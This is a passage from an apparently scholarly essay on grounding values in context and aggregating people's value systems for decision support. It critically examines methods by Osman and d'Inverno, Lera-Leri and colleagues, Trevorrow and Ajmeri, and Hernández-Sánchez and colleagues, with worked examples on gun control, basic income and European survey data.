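Osman and d'Inverno write that the labels above *even split* inherit its 0.9, but their averaging rule gives "fairness" 0.45. That is the mean of the two labels directly under it: "reciprocity", which leads to *offers* and *chosen* and so averages 0, and "fair treatment", which leads to *even split* and averages 0.9. To get 0.9 for "fairness", the algorithm would have to remove the zero branches before averaging, but Osman and d'Inverno describe their removal as an optional aid to viewing the finished graph. The discrepancy does not affect which month is fairer, but it would matter if the app had to weigh fairness against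 another value.

A similar problem arises when they score a community's behaviour. They multiply each property's importance by how well the behaviour satisfies it, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. If *offers* has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and *even split* has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9, the score is 0.95 ÷ 2 = 0.475. Counting *chosen* as a third property with zero importance would lower the score to 0.32. Giving a property zero importance therefore differs slightly from leaving it out, and a designer has to know which the community meant.

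The formulas for *offers* and *chosen* contain a more serious error. They divide a member's requests by her offers, or by the times others chose her, and require the result to be greater than 1. Someone who asks five times and offers once would therefore pass, while someone who does the reverse would fail. The score for *offers* also rises with this ratio, so a program built from it would reward the greed that the single parents wanted to prevent. Inverting the ratio fixes the problem, but parents who had agreed on the wording might never notice the error, since engineers write the property nodes.

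### Facts that count only within a context

The idea that something can have a status in one context and lack it elsewhere is older than this model. The philosopher John Searle analysed institutions as systems of rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed piece of paper is money only because a particular monetary system counts it as money. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot later developed a formal logic of such rules to explain how people in certain roles have the power to create institutional facts, as a priest does when marrying a couple.

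Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, treat these rules as ways of classifying things. In lecture slides, Grossi uses an imaginary tribe invented by the legal philosopher Alf Ross, in which anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû". The rule is

C(tribe) ∩ Eating ⊆ Tû-tû,

where each term stands for a set of situations. Among the situations that belong to the tribe's context, all those in which someone eats the chief's food are also situations in which that person is tû-tû. If we drop the first term, the rule becomes a claim about anyone who eats the chief's food anywhere.

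The uHelp groundings fit this pattern, although a taxonomy scores degrees of fairness, while a counts-as rule only determines whether a case qualifies. Among the single parents, asking without giving counts as unfair. In the community supporting older people, any even split of the work counts as fair. Without their contexts, these rules would contradict each other about March, when two members asked for everything and the volunteers shared the work evenly. Once the contexts are included, the rules can conflict only over a situation that belongs to both communities.

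### When indexing resolves a conflict

An index can keep two groundings apart on paper in any dispute. For it to resolve the dispute in practice, three things have to be true:

1. The disagreement follows the context. People within each context mostly agree, and outsiders accept that the local grounding applies there.
2. The program or its users can tell which context a case belongs to.
3. No single decision binds people from both contexts.

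These conditions hold for funeral dress, an example Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) use in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*. They score how far doing an action promotes or demotes a value, and how far not doing it does. In Western cultures, wearing black to a funeral promotes respect and not wearing it demotes respect, whereas Asian cultures tend to favour white. The disagreement follows the tradition of the funeral, guests can usually find out what that tradition is, and what mourners wear in Lisbon doesn't constrain what mourners wear in Taipei. A program that advises guests on what to wear can therefore give each guest advice that fits the local tradition.

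This may never have been a grounding conflict. Perhaps everyone grounds respect in following the bereaved family's custom, which means black at one funeral and white at another. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) defines a value by functions that take both an action and a context as inputs, so a single function could cover both dress codes. *The Culture Within* (2026) goes further and warns, in its instructions for matching customs to values, that dress rules and other etiquette often express no value at all. The case is easy partly because few people believe that mourners in the other tradition are being disrespectful.

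The program can still get the context wrong. "Asian" is far too broad a category for advising a funeral guest. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for testing AI assistants, lists red and bright colours as taboo at Singapore Chinese funerals because they look celebratory, which rules out some clothes without requiring white. Knowing the city isn't enough either, since a funeral in Singapore may be Taoist, Muslim, Hindu or Christian, so a good program would ask about the family. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which generates test scenarios about cultural norms, instructs its scenario writer that a location sets the scene but does not establish every participant's beliefs or identity.

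Giving each country its own grounding works well enough for gun laws, because each country can legislate for itself. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes an Australian firearms act that makes gun ownership a privilege, conditional on public safety, and contrasts it with opinion in the United States, where 47 per cent of people in a survey thought it more important to protect the right to own guns than to control ownership. But the American figure was 81 per cent among Republican voters and 21 per cent among Democrats, and the two groups often live in the same city, under the same gun laws. The survey measured priorities, so it doesn't show how much of this division concerns the meaning of security. Some of it probably does, since Abia Alonso and colleagues observe that many people associate security with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun.

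Suppose a city council uses a program to assess a bill that would ban handguns. If the program defines security separately for each camp, it will report that the bill improves security for one camp and reduces it for the other. This may be useful to know, but the council still has to pass or reject the bill. The disagreement doesn't correspond to a difference in context here either, unless we treat each camp, or even each person, as a separate context. We can always do that, and it removes every grounding conflict from the model, but any decision that binds several people remains as hard as before.

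The council could decide less for everybody at once, for instance by allowing guns in homes and banning them in the street. This would satisfy some people on both sides, but a resident who fears the gun next door must still live under the rule for homes. How easily people can leave also matters. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that someone whose values clash badly with those of a community may look for another one, or stay and recognise its values without sharing them. Changing groups on an app is easy, while a city resident would have to move house.

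A decision that binds both contexts can also arise later. Suppose a charity funds both uHelp communities and wants to give a bonus to the fairer one. Their fairness scores measure different things, so comparing them would be meaningless. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes one shared grounding per society for a similar reason, arguing that people's value systems can't be interpreted and compared without one. Communities that use an index give up this common measure, and the loss may not matter until somebody has to compare them.

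### Splitting the label

A designer can also replace one label with several instead of attaching contexts to it. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose splitting "security" into "personal security" and "public security". Supporters of gun ownership would then rank personal security higher, and supporters of regulation public security. In a taxonomy, the designer would add both labels under "security" and let each person set how important each one is. People would then disagree about the weights, as with the two measures of income equality, and their answers would be easier to compare. The distinction also has some support outside the gun debate. *The Culture Within* uses a refined version of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, in which personal security is protection from immediate danger, illness or instability, and societal security is public order and collective safety.

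However, the split may not match the disagreement. A supporter of gun control may favour the ban for the sake of personal security, believing that a handgun in the house endangers the people who live there. A gun owner may believe that armed citizens deter crime and make the whole city safer. Both would reject the new labels for their views, and their dispute is now largely about the effects of guns, which relabelling cannot settle. If the two camps still rank the options differently when asked about personal security alone, the original conflict persists within that narrower value.

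Splitting works better when people had treated two separate things as one. "Gender equality at work" and "gender equality at home" are easy to keep apart, and someone can care about both without reinterpreting either. Splitting also adds work, because every new label needs its own property nodes and its own importance, and many people already find it hard to say how important a handful of values are to them.

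### People who belong to two contexts

Osman and d'Inverno say that a context could be defined by a set of properties and holds whenever all of them are satisfied, so two contexts can hold at the same time. If a single mother on uHelp asks for someone to sit with her elderly father, she is a single parent and the task supports an older person. Under the grounding for single parents, her request should count against her balance of give and take, but under the grounding for supporting older people, it should not. The definition doesn't determine which set of importances to use.

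The same woman might volunteer every week for older people and ask for help only among the single parents. Whether she is taking more than she gives depends on whether her visits to older people count as help in the parents' community. Theorists of counts-as rules have studied how one rule can build on another. *Governing Governance* (2017) explains that if using a credit card counts as paying, and paying counts as fulfilling an obligation, then using a credit card counts as fulfilling the obligation, but only if the contexts of the two rules are compatible. In the woman's case, one community has the rule that visiting an older person counts as volunteering, and the other has the rule that volunteering earns the right to ask for help. Under this logic, her visits earn her that right only if the two rules are linked, and the communities have to decide whether to create the link.

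A designer could treat each overlap as a further context with its own importances. This is practical for two communities, but ten contexts that can overlap freely have 1,013 possible overlaps, and somebody would have to supply the importances for each. It is often better to look for an option that satisfies both groundings. In one *CultureConverse* scenario, a young Singapore Chinese woman who works night shifts has to hold rites in a small flat on the seventh day after a death in her family. An assistant fails if it recommends skipping the rites or hiding the death from her employer. It succeeds if it suggests a short schedule that fits around her shifts, with relatives taking over some duties and quiet substitutes for anything that would disturb the neighbours. There may be no such option when the duties exclude each other, for example if the family requires her to be there all night.

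Contexts can also change during a single conversation. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, notes that a care robot may need to act on very different values with a patient than with a professional or a family member. If a patient's daughter walks in while the robot is discussing his medication with him, the grounding of privacy that allowed the conversation may now forbid it. The robot has to notice the change and know whether the patient makes an exception for his daughter.

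### Disputes over where a boundary lies

People who accept that each context has its own grounding may still disagree about where one context ends. Grossi's formula does not settle whether a visitor who eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû. That depends on whether the visit falls within the tribe's context, and the tribe and the visitor may disagree about that. On uHelp, the community supporting older people might let anyone over 65 ask for help without giving any. A 63-year-old with bad hips could object that the exemption should depend on need instead of age. Her objection is about fairness, so the dispute about the boundary is again a dispute about what fairness means in practice.

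People sometimes agree more easily on a boundary than on a value. They can fix an age limit before they know whom it will exclude, and many will accept a slightly arbitrary line if it is clear. But they must be able to identify the boundary without already knowing which grounding applies. On the strongest reading that Grossi and colleagues distinguish, a counts-as rule is constitutive, meaning it helps define the context, much as the rules of chess define chess. If the older people's community is defined as the group whose members may ask without giving, appealing to the context cannot justify that rule. uHelp largely avoids this problem as long as each user chooses a community when joining and knows its rule.

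A program might instead learn the boundaries from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) list this as future work, including whether a system could infer how far each context extends. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a longer draft of the label-splitting proposal, also treats how to define contexts and how they relate to each other as an open issue that some empirical work has begun to explore. Learning could usefully show where people's judgements change, but they may change for bad reasons. If uHelp's users expected women to volunteer more than men before asking for anything, the program could infer two contexts and apply a different standard of give and take to each sex.

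## Combining rival groundings into one

A city council must either pass or reject a handgun ban, so it cannot give each camp its own grounding of security. It could instead calculate a single grounding from everyone's. Researchers call this *aggregation* and the result a *consensus grounding*, even if nobody has agreed to it.

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual opinions into collective ones, offers many rules for combining people's rankings of candidates or policies. A rule for combining values has to do more, because it must combine people's groundings as well as their weights. In 2025, Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of only one published method that combines both, introduced by Lera-Leri and colleagues in 2022.

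### How the method works

Lera-Leri and colleagues represent each person's grounding as a *judgement matrix*, a table with a row for every value and a column for every action. The entry J[v, a] measures, from −1 to 1, how far action a promotes or demotes value v. A second table of the same shape rates not doing each action. The person's weights are pairwise preferences between values, where 0.5 means indifference and 0.75 a fairly strong preference for one value over the other.

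The consensus grounding J* is the table that minimises

[ Σ sᵢ × |Jᵢ[v, a] − J*[v, a]|ᵖ ]^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all people, values and actions, and over both kinds of table. The number sᵢ is the influence of person i, and p is a number from 1 upwards. A separate calculation of the same form produces the consensus preferences between values. Neither calculation uses anything from the other, which causes trouble later.

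For any finite p, each cell of the table contributes separately to the sum, so we can see the effect of p by looking at one cell. Abia Alonso (2025) uses the numbers 5, 9 and 10 in a master's thesis on aggregation. Divided by ten, they could be three people's judgements of how far a handgun ban promotes security.

| Rule | Consensus | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
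| p = 1 (median) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| p = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Each rule gives the lowest figure in its own column. At p = 1, the person who said 0.5 has no more influence than if he had said 0.8. As p rises, large gaps count for more and the consensus moves towards his judgement. At p = ∞, only the largest gap counts, so the consensus is halfway between the lowest and highest judgements, however many others lie between them.

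Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work in calling p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. The second label is misleading, because egalitarians usually worry about people who are badly off, and a person with extreme opinions may be doing well. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = ∞ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, so that people with restricted mobility count for more. This works if their judgements lie at one end of the scale, but the rule gives just as much influence to people at the other end, who may simply resent paying for ramps.

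### Adoption and divorce in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their method on the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. They treated each of 34 countries as one person and considered two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples.

The survey did not ask how either action relates to either value, so the researchers constructed the numbers from three other questions. They measured a country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness as the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, which was 0.94 in Georgia and 0.22 in Czechia. For adoption, they used a question on whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. Religious respondents' answers became the country's judgement of adoption under religiosity, and non-religious respondents' answers became its judgement under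 permissiveness. They did the same for divorce with a question on whether it can be justified. They reversed the sign of each judgement to get the judgement of not doing the action.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, repeated the exercise with more values of p. The table gives their results for adoption. The last column combines them into an overall score, weighted by the preferences.

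| Influence of countries | p | Preference for religiosity | Adoption under religiosity | Adoption under permissiveness | Adoption overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 | −0.17 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 | −0.032 | −0.13 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.11 |
| By population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 | −0.03 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 | −0.12 |

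At p = 1, weighting countries by population instead of equally changes the judgement of adoption under permissiveness from −0.054 to 0.187, and the overall score from negative to positive. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the shift to populous countries such as Germany, France and Britain. Raising p to 2 with the same population weights makes the overall score negative again. Whoever sets p and the country weights can therefore decide the outcome without changing any of the answers.

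At p = ∞, population makes no difference. The preference for religiosity is 0.58, the midpoint between Georgia's value and Czechia's, and the values for the other 32 countries could change to anything between those two without affecting it.

The formula sometimes has more than one solution. At p = 1 with equal influence, 17 countries prefer religiosity and 17 prefer permissiveness. The two middle countries are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and every value between them minimizes the sum of the gaps. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 and describe it as a barely noticeable preference for religiosity, but 0.49 fits equally well.

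The problem is worse at p = ∞, where the formula minimises only the largest gap in the table. That gap concerns adoption under permissiveness, which ranges from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so this gap cannot be smaller than 0.775. The other cells can take any value that keeps their own gaps within this limit. Divorce under religiosity can take any value from about −0.22 to 0.28, so the formula does not settle whether divorce demotes or promotes religiosity. This is probably why the 2022 and 2024 papers report different judgements of divorce under permissiveness at p = ∞, 0.234 and 0.159. Taking the midpoint of each cell separately would remove the ambiguity.

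These numbers are also probably not groundings, because they seem to measure how far two groups of people approve of the actions, not what those people understand by two values. Azerbaijan's −0.85 means that non-religious Azerbaijanis mostly doubt that same-sex couples make equally good parents. They could easily believe this and still agree that allowing adoption is permissive. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they only wanted to illustrate the method with a simplified example. A survey would have to ask about each value by name to find out how far Europeans' groundings conflict.

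A second dataset comes closer, because it uses people's own reasons. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to distribute 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices. For each of 795 participants, researchers estimated whether each of five values was relevant to each policy, and recorded a 1 or a 0. Lera-Leri and colleagues then computed the consensus:

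- At p = 1 every cell is 0, because no link between a value and a policy had majority support. The most popular link, between leadership and having the municipality take the lead, had 45 per cent.
- At p = ∞ every cell is 0.5, because each link had at least one supporter and at least one participant without it.
- At p = 2 each cell is the share of participants who made that link.

Only the mean preserves any information about what these residents thought. The result for p = ∞ is perfectly equal, with everyone exactly 0.5 away from the consensus in every cell, but the average gap is about seven times as large as at p = 1. The consensus on the importance of the values also becomes uninformative at p = ∞, where all five values tie. Cost-effectiveness ranks first when p is between 2 and 10.

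Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far each consensus lies from the results for p = 1 and p = ∞ before choosing p. The crossover point, where the consensus is equally far from both, depends on the data and can differ between groundings and weights. In the European example with population weights, p = 2.5 gives judgements closer to the p = ∞ result but preferences closer to the p = 1 result. The plots help people understand what a given p will do, but they give no reason to prefer one p to another.

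### Guns and security

Abia and colleagues object that combining opposed groundings can produce a consensus that represents nobody. If both camps in the gun debate consider security the most important value, the consensus will rank security first, but its grounding of that value may match neither camp's.

Suppose a city is evenly split over a handgun ban. Everyone gives security a weight of 0.7 and low public spending a weight of 0.3. Everyone also agrees that enforcing the ban would cost a little money, so they judge it at −0.2 on low spending. On security, supporters of gun control judge the ban at 0.8 and supporters of gun ownership judge it at −0.8. The mean is 0, so in the consensus the ban has no bearing on security. The ban's overall score is 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06, and it fails because of its cost, which both camps considered minor.

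The combined score of −0.06 is a fair summary, since it equals the average of the two camps' scores for the ban, 0.50 and −0.62. But a program that had to justify its advice would tell residents that the ban neither helps nor harms security, which none of them believes. This matters because one purpose of modelling values, rather than just counting votes, is to give reasons for decisions.

The median avoids the compromise that nobody holds, but only by adopting one side's grounding. If supporters of gun control make up 51 per cent of the city, the consensus grounding at p = 1 is theirs, and the other 49 per cent have no effect on it.

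Abia and colleagues suggest several solutions. The simplest is to combine personal groundings only when they differ slightly, and otherwise to get people to agree on a definition first. Designers could also split the label, or form a separate consensus for each cluster of similar groundings. They could also limit how widely the judgements may vary and leave out any value that exceeds the limit. In the example, this would remove security, and the program would judge the ban on cost alone, with a score of −0.2. Disagreement about security would thus make the program ignore the value that everyone considers most important. The limit seems more useful as a signal for the program to stop and refer the matter to people.

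Anyone who gives these replies concedes most of the objection. Averaging is a reasonable way to smooth out small differences, such as whether a street light improves security by 0.5 or 0.6, but it does little to resolve a real conflict over what security requires.

### When the consensus reverses a unanimous judgement

Combining the groundings in the gun example doesn't affect the decision because everyone has the same weights. If people differ in both weights and groundings, the decision can go wrong too. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Ana cares mostly about fairness and thinks the payment is fair because everybody gets the same, though she believes the taxes to fund it would restrict freedom. Ben cares mostly about freedom and likes the payment because it lets people turn down bad jobs, but he thinks it's unfair to pay people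 who choose not to work.

| | Weight of fairness | Weight of freedom | Judgement under fairness | Judgement under freedom | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.62 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Consensus | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Ana and Ben both support the policy, each with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. But averaging their weights and their judgements separately produces a consensus against it.

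This happens because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance, which measures whether people who give a value more weight also tend to judge the action more favourably under that value. For Ana and Ben, the covariance is 0.36 for each value, and the total of 0.72 is the difference between −0.1 and 0.62. The covariance is zero if everyone has the same weights or if everyone has the same grounding. It may well be large in political disputes, where people who support a policy tend to believe that it serves the values they care about most.

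Whether the choice of method matters depends on the data. Calculating an overall score for adoption in each of the 34 European countries and then averaging the scores gives −0.128. Averaging preferences and judgements separately, with equal influence, gives −0.135. In these data, the more religious countries tend to judge adoption more harshly under both values, so the two covariances have opposite signs and almost cancel.

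The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit popularized a related problem as the "discursive dilemma". In one example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that a valid contract existed and that the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
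| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgements for every combination of individual opinions if it treats all judges alike and all propositions alike. Lera-Leri and colleagues' method resembles a vote on the premises, with groundings and weights as the premises and the overall score as the conclusion. Its result for Ana and Ben is harder to defend than the court's finding of liability, because at least one judge thinks the defendant is liable, whereas neither Ana nor Ben opposes the basic income.

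### Aiming at the decisions

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle they call *minimal decision divergence*. It requires the consensus to lead to decisions as similar as possible to those each person's own value system would lead to. Their example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Each resident's value system would favor a certain set of projects, and the consensus should favor a set that differs from these as little as possible. For Ana and Ben, any consensus that follows the principle will support the basic income.

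However, the principle does not determine what the consensus grounding should be. Ana's and Ben's value systems both give a score of 0.62, so both fit perfectly. A system that judges the basic income at 0.62 under both fairness and freedom fits just as well, whatever weights it uses. Considering more policies does not help, because each new policy adds a column of judgements that we can fill in the same way. A designer would need a second rule to choose among the candidates, such as preferring the grounding closest to those people actually hold. Even then, the consensus might support the right policies for reasons nobody accepts, as it did in the gun example.

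Abia Alonso and colleagues leave a method for future work, but Abia Alonso's thesis develops something close to one. His method looks for weights that bring each action's consensus score as near as possible to people's individual scores. He assumes that everyone in a given context shares the same grounding. Where they don't, he would split the label. Under this assumption, he proves that at p = 2 his method gives the same weights as averaging everyone's weights, as expected, because the covariance is zero when groundings are shared.

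At other settings of p, the two methods often disagree. In random trials with five people and five values, they ranked the values in the same order only 20 per cent of the time at p = 1 and 30 per cent at p = ∞. So the choice to aim at decisions can matter even among people who agree on what their values mean. But the thesis cannot help Ana and Ben, because they do not share a grounding of either value.

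One could also defend the reversal on the grounds that Ana and Ben's agreement is a kind of coincidence, since each rejects the other's reason for supporting the basic income. If the city wants a model of its residents' values to guide decisions on policies nobody has considered yet, an agreement that rests on contradictory reasons is of little use. This is a fair point about new policies, but when the city is deciding on the basic income itself, it is hard to see what either of them would gain from a consensus that rejects it.

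### Exaggeration

All these calculations assume that people report their judgements honestly. Suppose five people judge a handgun ban under security at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The median, the mean and the midpoint are all 0.3. The person at 0.5 wants a higher result, so she claims her judgement is 1.

| Rule | Honest result | Result if she reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
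| Midpoint | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Under the mean, her exaggeration moves the result by a fifth of the change in her report. Under the midpoint, it moves the result by half of that change, and she could get exactly the 0.5 she wants by reporting 0.9. If everyone exaggerates under the mean, the reports pile up at −1 and 1, and the consensus reflects little more than how many people are on each side.

Under the median, she gains nothing by misreporting her position. She is already above the middle person, so reporting a higher position has no effect, and reporting one below the middle could only pull the result away from her. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that nobody can gain by misreporting under the median when positions lie on a single scale and everyone wants the result as close as possible to their own. He also showed that, among rules that use only people's preferred positions and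 treat everyone alike, only the median and variants that add some fixed votes have this property.

This is a strong argument for p = 1, but it applies less well to a whole value system than to one cell. People usually care about the decision, and may misstate a judgement they don't care about to get the decision they want. In the contract case, Judge B thinks there was a valid contract but that the defendant did not break it. If the court votes on the premises, his honest answers help make the defendant liable. But if he falsely denies that there was a contract, his vote creates a majority against it, and the defendant will not be held liable, which he thinks is the right verdict. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question is a median, so Moulin's result protects the vote on each premise taken alone against this kind of misstatement, but does not protect the verdict.

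Taking the median of people's overall scores for a single policy would restore the protection, because each person would then report a position on what they want to influence. This is another advantage of aiming at decisions, although it produces no grounding.

Exaggeration was probably not a serious problem in the European Values Study, because nothing the respondents cared about depended on the consensus. It would become one if a government announced that it would use such a survey to allocate money. The midpoint would then be a particularly risky choice, because it is meant to protect people with unusual views, so people could gain by pretending to have them.

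### Deriving the rule from people's own principles

Instead of having a designer choose p, Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, try to derive it from the people concerned. Their method, HCVA, asks each person how strongly they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism as a principle for the group. It then has three steps:

1. Combine these preferences many times, starting at p = 1 and raising p by 0.1 each time, until the result hardly changes.
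2. Average the results, and select the p whose result is closest to that average.
3. Use this p to combine everyone's groundings and weights.

The test of HCVA used data from 23 countries in the European Social Survey. The values were traditionalism and hedonism, and the action was a social benefit scheme for the whole EU. Respondents who agreed that a fair society should have only small differences in living standards were counted as egalitarian, and those who disagreed were counted as utilitarian. This is a rough measure of people's principles, because someone can want incomes to be similar and still think the median is the best way to combine opinions.

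HCVA produced p = 2.5. Trevorrow and Ajmeri then let each country "vote" for the consensus closest to its own value system. HCVA got ten votes, a simpler rule got seven, and three other methods shared the remaining six. The simpler rule uses the p whose result lies halfway between the p = 1 and p = ∞ results. This gave p = 2.2 and a consensus almost identical to HCVA's, with the same judgements of the benefit scheme to two decimal places. The halfway rule also won seven of eight further tests with artificial data on people's principles. Since it uses no information about those principles, there is little evidence so far that asking people about them makes the consensus more representative of their values. Arguably, people have a claim to be asked anyway, and Trevorrow and Ajmeri find that HCVA performs best if the comparison also counts how well each method fits people's principles.

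A more basic problem is that HCVA, as described, does not seem to respond to which principle people prefer. Suppose three people's preferences for egalitarianism are 0.5, 0.9 and 1. As p rises, the combined preference falls from 0.9 towards 0.75, and the method selects an intermediate p. Now suppose the three lean just as strongly towards utilitarianism, with preferences of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The combined preference rises from 0.1 towards 0.25, and the method selects the same p. The chosen p therefore depends on how people's preferences are spread out, not on which principle they favour. A designer could fix this by translating the average preference directly into a value of p, but would then have to decide which p should correspond to an average of, say, 0.8.

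HCVA also gives people another question to answer strategically. Trevorrow and Ajmeri note that someone in a minority might claim to be more egalitarian than they are to give their own values more influence. They set this possibility aside by assuming that people answer as if they did not know their own position in society, an idea they borrow from Rawls. Rawls meant it as a thought experiment about what would be fair, but survey respondents do know their position and could still answer strategically.

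## Forming several agreements instead of one

If supporters and opponents of gun control average their groundings of security, the result represents neither side. They might do better to reach two agreements, one in each camp. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that forms the groups and their agreements at the same time. It covers how much weight people give each value as well as how they ground it.

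### How the groups form

Each person starts with a table that rates every option on every value (their decision matrix) and with a set of weights. They also state two limits on how far they are willing to move, one for the ratings and one for the weights. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Link any two people whose ratings and weights are closer together than both people's limits allow.
2. Move each person's ratings and weights a little towards those of their neighbours in the network.
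3. Pull each person back a little towards the ratings and weights they started with. This pull fades over time.
4. Measure the distances again, drop links that have become too long and add any new ones that the limits permit.

People who are connected, directly or through others, all end up with the same ratings and weights, which are the group's agreement. Anyone without a link keeps their own value system.

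The pull in the third step is stronger for values that a person cares about. Moving someone's rating from xᵢ to x costs them ((x − xᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ))², where wᵢ is their weight for the value concerned. The group settles on the rating with the lowest total cost, which is a weighted average:

x* = Σ [xᵢ/(1 − wᵢ)²] ÷ Σ [1/(1 − wᵢ)²].

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. The friends rate both options from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. They rate the safety of the private car 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain average is 3.5, but the formula gives 3.05. The second friend cares most about safety and has an influence of 1/(1 − 0.6)² = 6.25, compared with 1/(1 − 0.2)² = 1.56 for the first.

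Whether all four reach an agreement depends on their limits. We measure distance as the square root of the summed squared differences over all six ratings. The third and fourth friends are 4.7 apart, the second and third are 6.6 apart, and the first and second are 8.1 apart. The first friend is much further from the third and fourth. Suppose everyone has the same limit for ratings and a limit for weights wide enough to allow all these links.

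| Limit | Groups | Agreed safety of the private car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Third and fourth together, the others alone | 1.85 (the others keep 7 and 3) |
| 7 | Second, third and fourth together, the first alone | 2.50 (the first keeps 7) |
| 8.2 | All four together | 3.05 |

The last row shows that the method can place someone in an agreement beyond their limit. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an acceptable agreement as one within each member's limit, measured from the value system that member started with. But the method links people by their current positions, which have already moved. With a limit of 8.2, the first friend initially links only to the second, follows him towards the other two, and finishes 8.6 away from his original ratings. A designer could fix this by comparing the final agreement with everyone's original ratings and releasing anyone whose limit it exceeds.

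### Letting the people who care most define a value

This method gives people more influence over the grounding of a value the more weight they place on it, which avoids a problem with averaging weights and judgements separately. Ana and Ben both supported a basic income, she for fairness and he for freedom, yet separate averaging scored it −0.1. If their limits are wide enough for them to link, the new formula gives Ana 81 times as much influence as Ben over the grounding of fairness, and Ben 81 times as much as Ana over the grounding of freedom. The basic income then scores 0.78 under both values, so the agreement supports it. Ana has to accept almost all of Ben's view of what promotes freedom, but she places little weight on that value.

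This seems a sensible division of labour between two people who specialise in different values. It works less well when one person has more lopsided weights than everyone else, because influence grows very steeply as a weight approaches 1. For example, raising a weight from 0.8 to 0.9 quadruples the person's influence. Someone who wants to control the definition of fairness therefore has a strong reason to claim they care about nothing else. Claiming a narrow limit gains them nothing inside a group, since limits affect only who joins.

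### Dutch residents and European countries

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, using value systems estimated for 876 participants, six policies and five values. Nobody had asked the residents how far they would move, so the researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on the distances between pairs of participants. With the limits at the lower quartile of these distances, the method produced 45 groups, most of them very small and many with only one person. It produced eight groups with the limits at the median, three at the upper quartile and one at the largest distance. The average distance between two members' ratings within a group was 2.47 with one group and 0.84 with eight.

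The researchers preferred the eight groups and ranked the policies for each of them using TOPSIS, a standard procedure that favours options close to an imaginary option that scores best on every value. The policy "become the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands" ranked first for one group and last for another.

Such rankings need careful reading because the ratings are only ones and zeros that record whether a value is relevant to a policy. Lera-Leri and colleagues explain that all the estimates start from the same table, and the procedure changes a resident's cells where the resident's reasons conflict with the table or with each other. A 1 for nature and landscape shows that the resident connects the policy with nature, whether or not the policy is good for it, but TOPSIS counts the 1 in the policy's favour. A simple check would be to compare each group's ranking with the points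 its members gave the policies.

The second test reused the European survey data on divorce and adoption, treating each country as one participant. The method formed 11 groups with the narrowest limits, two with the middle limits and one with the widest. When there were two groups, the first contained most of Eastern Europe, Italy and Portugal, and the second was mainly Western European. According to Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, the first group leans towards religiosity and judges both divorce and adoption more favourably than the second.

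That would be a surprising result, and it appears to be a labelling mistake. The country data published by Lera-Leri and colleagues can be used to check this. The table compares the two groups' agreements with the average judgements in the 17 countries where most people call religion important and in the other 17.

| Judgement | More religious countries | Less religious countries | Agreement labelled permissive | Agreement labelled religious |
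|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption under religiosity | −0.51 | 0.06 | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| Adoption under permissiveness | −0.36 | 0.30 | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| Divorce under religiosity | −0.16 | 0.22 | −0.37 | 0.23 |
| Divorce under permissiveness | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

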